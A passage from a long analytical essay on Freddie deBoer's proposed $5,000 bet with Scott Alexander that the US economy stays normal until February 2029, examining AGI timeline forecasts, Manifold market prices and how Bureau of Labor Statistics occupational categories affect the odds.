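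Alexander replied in September 2024 with *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He corrected the decimal point, but he mainly objected to the assumption that an event is equally likely in every century. That assumption works for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on what people are doing, but not for nuclear weapons, which were far more likely to appear in the 20th century than in the one that began in 184,500 BC.

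Alexander's example was the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided a warning of incoming American missiles was mistaken. Alexander thought this was probably the closest humanity had come to destroying itself in 300,000 years, and it happened during deBoer's lifetime. The Cuban Missile Crisis, another candidate, was only about 20 years earlier.

He then tried counting other things instead of years. His estimates for deBoer's lifetime so far were as follows:

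| What one counts | Share that falls within the lifetime |
|---|---|
| Years, on deBoer's assumptions (for a full 100-year life) | 0.033% |
| People ever born | 7% are alive now |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | About 66% |
| Growth in world output, in proportional terms | About 20% |
| Growth in total factor productivity, in absolute terms | About 35% |
| Growth in total factor productivity, in proportional terms | About 15% |

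DeBoer used the 7% figure in his own post to argue that people overestimate how much of humanity is alive today. Counting people suits a question such as whether history's greatest playwright is alive now, but Alexander preferred to measure technical and economic change when the question is about inventions.

World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of current output was added in that time. Counting in dollars overstates the importance of recent growth, because a small percentage improvement to a huge economy adds more dollars than the invention of farming did. Alexander therefore also used logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight, and the share fell to about 20%.

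That 20% depends on where the count begins. A tripling of output is a fifth of all growth on a logarithmic scale only if world output started at around half a trillion dollars, when there were already large farming populations. If the count started instead with two million foragers, each living on the equivalent of $500 a year, world output would have grown 120,000-fold, and the tripling would make up a little over 9% of the total. That is about half of Alexander's estimate but still nearly 300 times deBoer's corrected figure.

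DeBoer had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that the great period of improvement ran from about 1830 to 1970, bringing electricity, sanitation, flight and modern medicine, and that everything since had been minor by comparison. Alexander answered with data on total factor productivity, which measures the growth in output that extra workers and equipment can't explain. That growth has slowed, but by his rough reading of one paper, about 15% of the proportional growth in total factor productivity had happened in deBoer's lifetime. He used that share as his estimate of the chance that the most exciting advance in history so far would fall within that lifetime.

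To estimate the chance of a Singularity, Alexander used the economist Robin Hanson's definition, a change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled 15% to get about 30%. (If each had an independent 15% chance of falling within a given life, the chance of at least one would be about 28%.) For an apocalypse, he suggested perhaps 7%, but said he didn't know how to do that calculation properly.

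Alexander is right on the central point that the chance of a technological upheaval in a given century depends on how much technology is changing. DeBoer's calculation leaves this out. Alexander's own estimate of 30% is much less reliable, because he derives it from only two events, whose dates and boundaries historians dispute.

Alexander's 7% also counts only people who have already been born, whereas deBoer asked about all of human history, including the future. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for deBoer's extra 50,000 years, another 6.5 trillion people would be born, and those alive today would make up only about 0.12% of the total. DeBoer's doubt that this is the most important period there will ever be is therefore more reasonable than Alexander allowed. But forecasting transformative AI only requires expecting a very large change soon, and even larger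 ones could come later.

Neither man's number is much help in judging the odds for February 2029. A 30% chance spread evenly over an 80-year life comes to a little over 1% for any three years. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy by the settlement date had to be relying mostly on evidence about AI, and Alexander argued that such evidence should outweigh any starting estimate. The prior probability that someone is born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, he wrote, but a newborn who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. One of deBoer's readers similarly argued that the rarity of plane crashes is no comfort to a passenger who has just seen a wing come off.

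DeBoer had accepted the principle behind these examples. He wrote that humans *could* live at a special time, but that this was an extraordinary claim and needed extraordinary evidence. Without the arithmetic, his principle amounts to a warning that feeling you live at a turning point proves nothing, because people in every age have felt the same. The warning is sound, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the evidence about AI is extraordinary enough.

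### Showing instead of predicting

DeBoer was skeptical because he hadn't seen evidence of the effects that AI's boosters predicted. He told TBPN that he wanted them "to do more showing and less predicting", and that if real AGI arrived, its effects would be so profound that nobody would need to argue about them. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he compared the maternal death rates in 1800 and 2000 as an example of what he wanted to see.

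This demand is fair for claims that AI has *already* transformed the economy, but too strict for claims about the future, which nobody can show in advance. A reader on Freddie deBoer's Substack asked whether, by this logic, he would also refuse to rule out a pregnant woman giving birth to a dog until he had seen the baby. People regularly make reasonable forecasts from what they know about causes and trends. And if a government starts planning for mass unemployment only after it arrives, it loses the years it could have used to prepare.

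DeBoer was making a forecast too. He described the idea that tomorrow will be more or less like today as "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". He is right about tomorrow, and it is still a good bet over three years, but since the Industrial Revolution it has usually been a bad one over several decades.

DeBoer had a more specific reason to expect AI to disappoint. Language models sometimes make things up, and he argued that for many important tasks even rare, unpredictable fabrications were intolerable. If someone has to check all the output, AI saves far less work. In a long footnote, he described a plausible future in which companies never manage to remove the human checker, AI revenue falls short of the investment, and lawsuits and regulation slow everything down. This is a substantive argument about AI's spread through the economy, and it would apply even to quite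 capable systems.

But he also made a much stronger claim, that language models cannot reason at all. His evidence included ChatGPT's loss at chess to a game console from 1978. A commenter on The Motte replied that if a program's answers are as good as an expert's, they are just as useful whether or not the program is really reasoning. DeBoer's claim was doubtful when he made it and untenable by late 2026, when AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He also wrote, in defense of the claim, that "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do", even though he asks to be shown results.

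### Which skepticism did he bet on?

AI skeptics hold a range of views, though people on both sides often treat skepticism as a single opinion. In December 2024, Casey Newton divided the debate into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think "AI is fake and it sucks". The second description fits deBoer poorly. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that Newton was wrong about both who the skeptics were and what they believed.

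DeBoer thinks AI has uses. He wrote in *No, I Mean It* that he was "not a total rejectionist", because predicting likely outputs from a huge amount of text can be a good method for many tasks. In his pessimistic footnote, people still use AI for summaries, search, translation and help with code. DeBoer (2025), in *So is Everybody Giving Up On, Like... Doing Things?*, said that he never used language models for his own writing, partly because he found their prose deficient and partly because he liked writing. He did sometimes use Bing to make the pictures for his posts.

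DeBoer believes AI is a useful but ordinary technology, meaning one that has consequences but "won't fundamentally alter the basic lived existence of the vast majority of people". DeLong expresses a similar view when he compares AI to the spreadsheet. The comparison isn't very dismissive, since offices around the world rely on spreadsheets.

In early 2026, two programmers who replied to the offer each guessed that AI made them 20% to 30% more productive. If every American worker gained that much within three years, deBoer would probably lose on the productivity condition. But software developers make up only about 1% of workers, so the same gain among them alone would barely change the national figures. AI could therefore be useful to programmers and still leave the economy normal, depending largely on how many other jobs see the same gain.

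The bet covers a narrower claim, that nothing drastic will happen to the US economy by February 2029. If AI is ordinary, deBoer should win unless some unrelated disaster breaks one of his conditions. But winning would not show that AI is ordinary, because AI could take longer to change the economy. Kling thought deBoer was more likely than not to win the three-year bet, but expected many or all of his benchmarks to be broken within six or eight years. One of the two programmers also had a gut feeling that deBoer would win, but expected "a pretty crazy ride" over the next 20 to 30 years.

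## How did Alexander answer, and was his answer consistent with his forecasts?

Alexander replied in two sentences, which *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes in full. He wrote that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy as profoundly as deBoer's terms required. He countered, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

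A forecaster's median date for AGI is the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of arriving. Alexander's median was later than February 2029, when the bet would be settled, so he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by then and an even smaller chance of transforming the economy. Because the stakes were even, accepting would have meant betting against his own forecast, unless he expected something other than AGI to break one of the 17 conditions.

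Reports differ on whether the two men had a bet. The newsletter says that Alexander accepted on condition of a longer period, but that was a counteroffer. TBPN Digest first says that deBoer "made a wager" with Alexander, then ends by saying that the bet was still unsettled on 18 February. Manifold asks its traders to suppose that the two had agreed to the original terms. DeBoer criticized the longer period in his TBPN interview, and there is no sign that the two ever agreed on terms.

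### Was it a motte-and-bailey?

DeBoer called Alexander's answer a motte-and-bailey, a maneuver in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a milder one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a kind of medieval castle, whose occupants could retreat from a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard (the bailey) to a fortified mound (the motte). Alexander himself had done a lot to popularize the term on Slate Star Codex.

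According to TBPN Digest, the inconsistency bothered deBoer more than the predictions. He was complaining about AI's boosters in general, and he named Amodei and Suleyman in the same interview. But the charge of inconsistency holds only if the same person made both claims. Suleyman expected AI to automate most office tasks within 18 months, while Alexander expected AGI in the early 2030s. The two disagreed, so Alexander didn't have to defend Suleyman's deadline.

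The charge holds against Alexander only if he predicted an economic upheaval by early 2029 and then backed away from it. The closest thing to such a prediction is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he helped to write. *AI 2027* opens with a prediction that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution "over the next decade". A decade from April 2025 ends in April 2035, less than a year before the earliest date that Alexander's counter-offer could refer to, so he was offering to bet on something close to the scenario's first sentence.

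The title still names a much earlier year, and in the story AI overtakes people well before 2029. If events had followed the story's schedule, deBoer would very probably have lost the three-year bet. Whether Alexander was retreating depends on how likely he and his co-authors had thought the story was.

### The most likely year and the median year

AI 2027 described one of many possible futures. On 22 November 2025, almost three months before deBoer's offer, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

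The most likely year and the median year can differ by several years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive later than that. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because an invention can't arrive in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

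This forecaster could write a story set in 2027 and honestly call it the most likely course of events, yet turn down an even-money bet on AGI by the end of 2028, because they would put the chance of AGI by then at only 35%.

In *Links For February 2026* (2026), Alexander gave a real example from the AI Futures Project's updated model. For an "automated coder", roughly an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company, the most likely date was 2027 or 2028 and the median was 2029 or 2030. He admitted that the gap between the two had been a big problem for the group, because it built its scenarios around the most likely dates and people got "confused and mad" when they heard the medians. A few lines later he summarized the new results as AGI "most likely in the early 2030s", which could refer to either the most likely date or the median.

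The update moved most of the group's dates three to five years later. Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, had moved his own published median from 2031, when *AI 2027* appeared, to 2033 by July 2025, after corrections to the group's model, and to 2035 by November. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead objected in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that the media had misreported the change, and said they had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

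The group therefore didn't invent its later dates to escape deBoer's challenge. An observer on X had commented on the change, and Alexander replied that his colleagues had redone the math, got a different answer and published it. He agreed it was ironic that the group had lengthened its forecasts just as everyone else was coming around to short ones. Alexander may have moved his own median too, but revising a forecast is a motte-and-bailey only if the forecaster still uses the old one when it's convenient.

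By October 2026 it was less clear that the group had been right to move. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had done better but had still expected too little. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. However, Todd was assessing forecasts of what AI could do, not of the economic outcomes in deBoer's conditions.

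DeBoer has a better case against the way AI 2027 was presented. AI 2027 had the year in its title and went more than seven months without a prominent note about the medians. In a later discussion of the group's forecasts, one commenter argued that the date was so central to the presentation that nobody should have been surprised when the public fixed on it. Someone who remembered little beyond the title could reasonably have expected Alexander to bet on 2029. The complaint about publicity is fair, but it doesn't show that he changed his claim under pressure.

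DeBoer's position has a similar weakness, because his bet covers a much milder claim than his essays make. By the standard he applied to Alexander, that could also look like a retreat to a claim that is easier to defend, although he was open about the terms.

### Alexander's probabilities in June 2026

Alexander gave one rough date in his February reply. He published fuller figures on 11 June in *My AI Opinions*, after what he called a minor spat with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI. He didn't name the person in his introduction, and four months had passed since the offer, so there is no good reason to assume it was deBoer.

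Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thought AI was already clever enough in one sense, since it could answer questions about quantum physics, which he considered harder than most office work. He thought it still fell short because it got confused, made things up, had a poor grasp of its situation and was bad at pursuing goals on its own. He relied partly on the research group METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. That length was growing exponentially, and if the trend continued, AI would match people near the early end of his range.

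AI could arrive sooner than the trend implied if it sped up its own development. Alexander called this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, because nobody knew what would happen when researchers had far more AI talent than computing power to run experiments on. Progress might fizzle out or "go vertical". AI could also arrive later if it needed to learn continuously on the job, or if the world ran short of computing power around 2028.

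Alexander left a 25% probability for dates after 2045, partly because he suspected he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also wanted to allow for the possibility that intelligent people who expected AI to be a normal technology were right, which is roughly deBoer's view.

Alexander's definition proved as open to interpretation as deBoer had warned. In the comments on the post, one reader thought Anthropic's model Fable already met it. Another replied that Fable still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense.

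The bet depends at least as much on Alexander's second forecast, for what he called the diffusion gap, the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The gap includes the time companies need to release the system, satisfy regulators and train the AI for particular jobs. Alexander gave a 25% chance that the gap would be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it would be shorter than ten. He gave no 75% figure because he expected other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

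Alexander started from the personal computer, which he estimated took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI had so far spread faster on nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies selling it, so he halved the figure to about 10 years. AI might also do much of the work of its own adoption. Firms that bought computers in the 1980s had to hire people to install and maintain them, but a firm that bought AGI could ask the AGI to do it.

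Regulation was Alexander's main reason for expecting a longer gap, and it accounted for almost all the probability he gave to a gap of more than ten years. But he noted that it had delayed even Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by only about five years. He expected AI to start in jobs that needed no government approval, and its record there to help win approval elsewhere.

His median estimate for the time from AGI to AI that was obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields was four years, compared with ten years for diffusion. So in most of the futures he imagined, AI would reach that level before ordinary offices had finished adopting human-level AI. DeBoer could win his bet in many of those futures even though Alexander was right about AI.

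### What the figures imply for February 2029

Some of Alexander's readers soon repeated deBoer's challenge. One told him that if he really gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, he should accept three-to-one odds that knowledge-work employment would be collapsing by the end of that year. Others answered that this ignored the diffusion gap, the delay between AI becoming able to do work and being widely used for it. One of them multiplied the two 25% figures and got a 1-in-16 chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by 2030.

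The same method works for deBoer's settlement date, 14 February 2029, with two assumptions. The first is that Alexander's probability of AGI rises steadily between the years he named. If he meant the end of each year, it rises from 25% at the end of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2034, or about 3.6 percentage points a year, and reaches 29% by the settlement date. If he meant the start of each year, it reaches 33%. Either way, the probability is roughly 30%.

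AI would then have to spread in time. Alexander published his figures two years and eight months before the settlement date, so even if AGI had arrived that same day, the diffusion gap would have had to be shorter than three years. He gave that a 25% chance. The second assumption is that the speed of diffusion doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, which allows the two numbers to be multiplied:

0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075

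Alexander's figures imply at most a 7% or 8% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by the settlement date. The chance should be lower than that, because AGI would probably arrive after June 2026, leaving less time for diffusion. If the 25% builds up evenly over the three years, the chance is about 4%.

The second assumption is more doubtful, because if AI becomes able to improve itself quickly, AGI will tend to arrive early and be good at installing itself. Early AGI and fast diffusion would then go together. Doubling the chance of fast diffusion to 50% would raise the limit to about 15%. Even if every company adopted AGI the moment it appeared, the chance would only be the 30% for AGI itself, which is still too low for an even-money bet.

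These forecasts only approximate Alexander's chances of winning. AI could do half of knowledge work without breaking any of the bet's conditions on jobs, if the people it displaced found other work. A condition could also fail long before AI had spread that far, perhaps because of a recession or because one small occupation collapsed. Still, his forecasts for AI gave him no reason to accept the bet, so his refusal was consistent with them.

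Alexander could have proposed different odds instead of a different date. With a 7.5% chance of winning deBoer's $5,000, he would have broken even on average by risking about $400. That bet would have tested both men's views by 2029, though deBoer might not have wanted to offer odds of 12 to 1.

### Did they support a bet on 2036?

The June figures make the counter-offer harder to defend. The table applies the same method to both dates and treats each year Alexander gives as the end of that year. The last row uses an assumed probability that rises evenly from 25% to 50% for diffusion gaps between three and ten years.

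| | By 14 February 2029 | By 14 February 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI has arrived | 29% | 53% |
| Highest chance that it has spread in the time available | 25% | 50% |
| Upper limit on the chance that AI does half of knowledge work | About 7% | About 26% |
| Estimate that allows for when AGI arrives | About 4% | About 19% |

If Alexander needed AI to do half of knowledge work to win, he would have had about one chance in five, and an even-money bet of $5,000 would have lost him about $3,100 on average. His central estimates of AGI in 2034 and ten years of diffusion after that point to a much later date, 2044.

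Alexander's offer fits what he said when he made it. If AGI arrived in 2031 or 2032 and took "a few years" to have profound effects, 2036 would be about the middle of his range. By June, his median for AGI was 2034, slightly later than "early 2030s" suggests, and his median for diffusion was ten years, much longer than "a few." He may have become more cautious in between, or he may have been thinking of different thresholds, since deBoer's conditions could fail well before AI was doing half of all knowledge work.

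Under the second explanation, Alexander would have needed about a 38% chance that a condition would fail in the futures where AI had *not* taken over half of knowledge work to have an even chance of winning in 2036. That is high if only AI can make a condition fail, but much more plausible if ordinary events can too, and over ten years they could.

DeBoer chose his limits for a three-year period, and "the same bet" would apply some of them to ten years. He would lose if productivity grew by more than 20%, which is about 1.8% a year over a decade. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, and ten years at that rate would add up to about 30%. He would also lose if the S&P 500 reached 325% of its starting level. In the ten years before the offer, it had risen by roughly 250%, to about 350% of its starting level. On this literal reading, Alexander could have won without AGI if American business had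 a decent decade.

The obvious fix is to keep the same yearly rates. Productivity would then have to grow by about 84% over the ten years to exceed its limit, and GDP by about 170%. These limits would be as demanding as deBoer's originals, and Alexander would be relying much more on AI to win. Alexander's two sentences don't show which version he had in mind, so they would have had to renegotiate most of the numbers before either man could tell whether the bet was good.

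DeBoer therefore had good reasons to be wary of the offer as written, including the risk that a war or a pandemic in the extra seven years would make him lose. But he objected to the longer period itself, which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI won't transform ordinary life at all. With properly adjusted limits, a bet on 2036 would have tested that view much better than a bet on 2029.

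## How likely was deBoer to win on the terms he wrote?

Most people who put a number on the three-year bet made deBoer a modest favorite. On 18 February 2026, four days into the period, the price on Manifold implied a 60% chance that he would meet all 17 conditions. By 23 February it was 61%, and the number of traders had risen from 153 to 182. Kling also put deBoer's chance at about 60%, but he excluded the condition that no occupational category loses half its jobs, which he thought deBoer might have been rash to write. His estimate for the full bet would presumably have been lower. A commenter on Kling's post put deBoer's chance at 50%.

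Some traders thought the market was far too pessimistic about deBoer's chances. One called the bet "an easy win for Freddie" and wouldn't give any condition more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, except perhaps the one on occupational categories. An automated account put his chances at 85% to 90%. Another trader said the account ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and found it curious that AI models consistently predicted so little change from AI. A third trader disagreed with both forecasts, expecting AI to replace people in many sectors, and thought it quite possible that at least one occupational category would lose half its jobs.

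### The price of each condition

On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following ways*, people could trade the conditions one at a time. These were the prices on 19 April 2026:

| Chance that the condition holds | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 92% | Gini coefficient; median wage in computer and mathematical occupations |
| 91% | Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 |
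| 89% | Inflation; unemployment; median household income relative to the mean |
| 88% | Fortune 500 profit margin |
| 87% | Labor force participation; S&P 500; employment in professional and business services; top 0.1%'s wealth share; college wage premium |
| 86% | GDP |
| 85% | Employment in the five white-collar occupations; top 1%'s income share |
| 78% | Productivity |
| 71% | Occupational categories |

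If the 17 conditions were independent, deBoer's chance of winning would be the product of their prices, about 8%. An automated comment on Manifold rounded every price to 90% and got 17%. It also correctly noted that multiplying was the wrong method, because economic indicators tend to move together.

At the other extreme, deBoer's chance of winning can't exceed the chance that his least likely condition holds, which is 71% at these prices. His chance would be that high only if the other 16 conditions all held whenever no occupational category had lost half its jobs.

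DeBoer's chance of winning should be much nearer 71% than 8%, because a single event could break many conditions at once. If AI replaced most office workers, for example, employment would collapse in professional services and in deBoer's five white-collar occupations, and the college wage premium would probably shrink. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an upheaval that breaks all 17 conditions, and that otherwise only the occupational condition is at risk, with a 21% chance of failing. The other 16 conditions would then each have a 90% chance of holding, the occupational one would have a 71% chance, and deBoer would win 71% of the time. The actual prices roughly fit this pattern, except for productivity.

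The bet's conditions are less closely linked than in this example, since different upheavals would break different ones. An AI boom could push productivity over its limit while unemployment stayed low, and a financial crash could push unemployment over its limit while productivity stayed within its own. A small occupation could also collapse in an otherwise ordinary economy. So deBoer's chance of winning should be somewhat below the cap, which is consistent with the 61% that traders gave him in February.

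Judging by the prices, traders also seem to have thought that if deBoer lost, it would usually be because of a general upheaval rather than one unlucky statistic. The 17 conditions' chances of failure add up to 230%, so traders expected an average of 2.3 conditions to fail. If deBoer had a 39% chance of losing, about six conditions would fail in the average future where he lost (2.3 divided by 0.39).

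The same arithmetic applies to Kling's 60%, which left out the occupational condition. Using the traders' 71% for that condition, and assuming it is independent of the others, his estimate for the full bet would fall to about 43%. It would stay at 60% only if the occupational condition could fail only when another condition also failed.

### Why the prices are rough

Some of the separate prices are hard to take literally. For example, an 8% chance that the Gini coefficient reaches 0.60 by February 2029 looks much too high. The Census Bureau's usual measure has risen by only about 0.1 in the past half-century and would have to rise slightly more than that in three years.

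Traders had little reason to correct such a price. Someone who was certain the Gini condition would hold could pay 92 mana, Manifold's play currency, and collect 100 in February 2029, a profit of less than 9% over nearly three years, or about 3% a year. A trader can often make as much within days on a question that is about to close. One commenter on Manifold gave useful figures on employment but said they didn't make long-term bets.

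Traders can also profit before the market resolves. One reader of deBoer's Substack bet heavily on normality when the market opened, and was soon in the running for promotion to one of Manifold's higher ranks. The reader profited because other people then moved the price, so the gain didn't depend on what the economy does in 2029.

There was almost no trading after early March. Manifold's market on the separate conditions gained one trader between 8 March and 19 April. Fifteen of its 17 prices didn't move, and the other two moved by one and two percentage points. The April prices therefore reflect the opinions of a few dozen people in February and early March.

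The price for the whole bet is probably more reliable, because traders would earn more by correcting it. A trader who thought deBoer's true chance was 85% could buy at 61% and expect to gain about 39% over three years, or roughly 12% a year. But that market was small too. One trader had a standing offer to bet 2,000 mana against deBoer at 66%, with more available. Pushing the price past that offer would have taken nearly 3,900 mana, compared with about 40,000 in total trading so far.

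Manifold's 61% could be too high or too low. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, found that Manifold's traders tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes". On this bet "yes" means that deBoer wins, so the same bias would make 61% too high. However, the post described the bias as predicting that things will happen when they don't, and deBoer wins if nothing dramatic happens. People who enjoy betting on dramatic events would have bet on "no", which would make 61% too low.

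Another Manifold market offers a rough check. Alexander had asked whether, by 2028, there would be a visible break in the trend of US GDP, GDP per person, unemployment or productivity that most economists attributed to AI. In June 2026 the market had 618 traders and a price of 42%, as listed in Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. A visible break is much milder than anything in deBoer's terms. A few years of 4% productivity growth might well count as one, and he would still win comfortably. His bet runs somewhat longer, but the chance that AI pushes the economy past his limits should still be well under 42%. A 39% chance of losing therefore makes sense only if he could often lose for another reason, most plausibly the occupational condition.

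These prices all predate the second half of 2026, when AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Traders might reasonably give deBoer somewhat worse odds now on the conditions that AI could affect directly.

### How many occupational categories are there?

The *Standard Occupational Classification*, which federal agencies use to sort jobs, has four levels, and deBoer didn't say which he meant by "BLS occupational category". The table shows the number of categories at each level and which one includes interpreters and translators. Job counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The last column assumes, for illustration, that each category has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years.

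| Level | Categories | The one that includes interpreters and translators | Jobs, May 2025 | Chance that at least one category halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2,046,290 | 2% |
| Minor group | 98 | Media and communication workers | 613,530 | 9% |
| Broad occupation | 459 | Miscellaneous media and communication workers | 84,520 | 37% |
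| Detailed occupation | 867 | Interpreters and translators | 52,060 | 58% |

The last column shows what a reader on Freddie deBoer's Substack called a "multiple-comparisons problem". Someone who checks enough categories will probably find an extreme result somewhere, even if one is very unlikely in any single category. The reader may have been Alexander, because the next commenter called him Scott and asked to be unblocked on his blog, but nothing else confirms this.

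The table understates the gap between the levels, because employment changes by a smaller percentage in large groups than in small ones. If every interpreter and translator in the country lost their job, the detailed occupation would disappear and the broad one would shrink by 62%, so deBoer would lose on either reading. The minor group would shrink by only 8% and the major group by less than 3%.

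DeBoer almost certainly had large groups of occupations in mind, because he wanted to bet on whether the economy would stay recognizable, and the fate of one small occupation is weak evidence of that. One trader on Manifold took "category" to mean the 23 major groups. Another replied that in the BLS manual the word refers to the narrow occupations. The technical note to the agency's May 2025 figures supports this, describing the roughly 830 occupations in its employer survey as "occupational categories". (The survey leaves out the military and combines some of the smallest occupations.) Someone reading the terms literally would therefore have a good case for the narrow meaning, which hurts deBoer most.

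The market price of 71% doesn't fit either reading well. If all traders had assumed the bet meant detailed occupations, the price would imply that each occupation had only about a 1-in-2,500 chance of losing half its jobs. If they had all assumed major groups, it would imply about a 1-in-70 chance for each group, which is high because most of the groups employ millions of people. Traders were probably averaging over the two readings. For example, someone who gave deBoer a 95% chance with major groups and 25% with detailed occupations would arrive at 71% if they thought he was about twice as likely to have meant major groups.

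Kling worried that some tiny category might go from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and lose deBoer the bet, but 200,000 jobs is quite large for a category in the classification. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, prosthodontists, the dentists who fit crowns and dentures, hold 870 jobs. Farm labor contractors hold 310, so deBoer could lose $5,000 if 155 of them found other work.

One of his readers proposed counting only categories above a minimum size, such as a million jobs. This simple change would have removed nearly all of the problem.

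### Interpreters and translators

Traders who expected deBoer to lose on this condition often pointed to translators. Language models translate well, and one trader on Manifold argued that wider use of today's technology might be enough to break the condition.

The employment figures show no sign of this so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 52,170 interpreters and translators in May 2021, 51,560 in May 2023 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*) and 52,060 in May 2025. The count would have to fall to about 26,000 for deBoer to lose.

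Although the total is flat, employment seems to be shifting between industries. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of interpreters and translators fell from 20,490 to 18,150 in the industry group that includes translation agencies, and rose from 9,710 to 10,270 in elementary and secondary schools. Schools and hospitals together employed nearly 30% of the total in 2023. Much of the work there is in-person interpreting, sometimes in sign language, which AI will probably replace more slowly than document translation.

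The employer survey excludes freelancers, who are probably the most exposed to AI. According to Slator, a news site about the language industry, BLS estimated that translators and interpreters held about 78,300 jobs in 2023 and that 32% of these workers were self-employed. Even in a count that included freelancers, the total would fall by only about a third if all of them quit. Translators are therefore a less obvious way for deBoer to lose than they first appear, though their number could still fall by half if agencies and large employers start cutting jobs quickly.

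### How often do occupations halve?

The reader who raised the multiple-comparisons problem also asked how often a BLS category had lost half its jobs within three years. Nobody in the thread answered, and no published count seems to exist. One trader on Manifold was "pretty sure" that it had happened several times in periods nobody would call disrupted, but admitted they hadn't done the research.

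Counting the cases would be harder than it sounds. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics discourages using its employer survey to follow occupations over time. Sampling error or changes in how the agency classifies jobs can produce false cases, and the survey can also miss real ones.

Sampling error is negligible for an occupation as large as translators. The relative standard error of the 2023 estimate, its typical sampling error as a share of the total, was 2.7%, or about 1,400 jobs. A false halving would require an error more than ten times that size. Sampling error can matter for very small occupations. Suppose an occupation's true employment doesn't change, but each estimate has a relative standard error of 30%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the second estimate has about a 7% chance of being less than half the first. With ten such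 occupations, the chance of at least one false halving would be about 50%. With a relative standard error of 10%, the chance for any one occupation is well below 1 in 100,000, so nearly all the risk would come from the smallest occupations.

Reclassification can affect categories of any size. A trader on Manifold pointed out that BLS had expected jobs in healthcare support to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, but they grew by 88%. Much of that growth came from the 2018 classification, which moved personal care aides into healthcare support from another major group. The group they left lost about two-fifths of its jobs without anyone becoming unemployed. In 2017 the employer survey also replaced 21 detailed occupations with 10 combined ones, and a bettor determined to win could argue that the original 21 had lost all their jobs.

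Lightcast's *OES Time Series Data Overview* also reports that unannounced changes in how BLS ran the survey caused large, unexplained jumps in the estimates from one year to the next. Lightcast, which sells labor-market data, said that finding and correcting these jumps was the hardest part of turning the survey into a usable history.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics aims to finish a new version of the classification at the start of 2027, for first use in 2028. Judging by the bureau's account of earlier revisions, the employer survey will then need three years to adopt it fully. This shouldn't matter if the bettors settle on 14 February 2029 using the latest published figures, which will describe May 2027, but it could matter a great deal if they agree to wait for later ones.

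The survey's three-year pooling can also hide a real collapse. The last estimates from before the bet began are for May 2025, and two of their six rounds of responses will also count toward the May 2027 estimates. If BLS just averaged the six rounds, which is cruder than its actual method, and an occupation was stable until May 2025 and then shrank at a constant rate, the occupation would have to lose about 93% of its jobs by May 2027 before the published figure fell by half. If the starting point were May 2026, the two sets of estimates would share four of their six rounds, and the published figure could not fall by half even if the occupation vanished.

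The monthly household survey would show a collapse sooner and would include freelancers. But it covers only about 60,000 households, which probably include no more than a few dozen translators, so its figures for small occupations fluctuate widely.

On the official employer figures, a *real* collapse in a mid-sized occupation such as translation is therefore unlikely to lose deBoer the bet. Noise in an occupation with a few hundred workers is much more likely to. If "category" means a major group, neither problem is serious, and deBoer's overall chance of winning was probably above 80%, given how far the economy would have to move to break any of his other conditions. If it means a detailed occupation, he may well have been more likely to lose than to win.

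### What the bet was worth to Alexander

In an even-money bet, the break-even probability is 50%. With deBoer's chance at 61%, Alexander had a 39% chance of gaining $5,000 and a 61% chance of losing it:

0.39 × $5,000 − 0.61 × $5,000 = −$1,100

Accepting would have cost him $1,100 on average. For the bet to be fair at that price, Alexander should have risked only about $3,200 against deBoer's $5,000. The other estimates give very different answers:

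| Estimate | DeBoer's chance | Alexander's average result |
|---|---|---|
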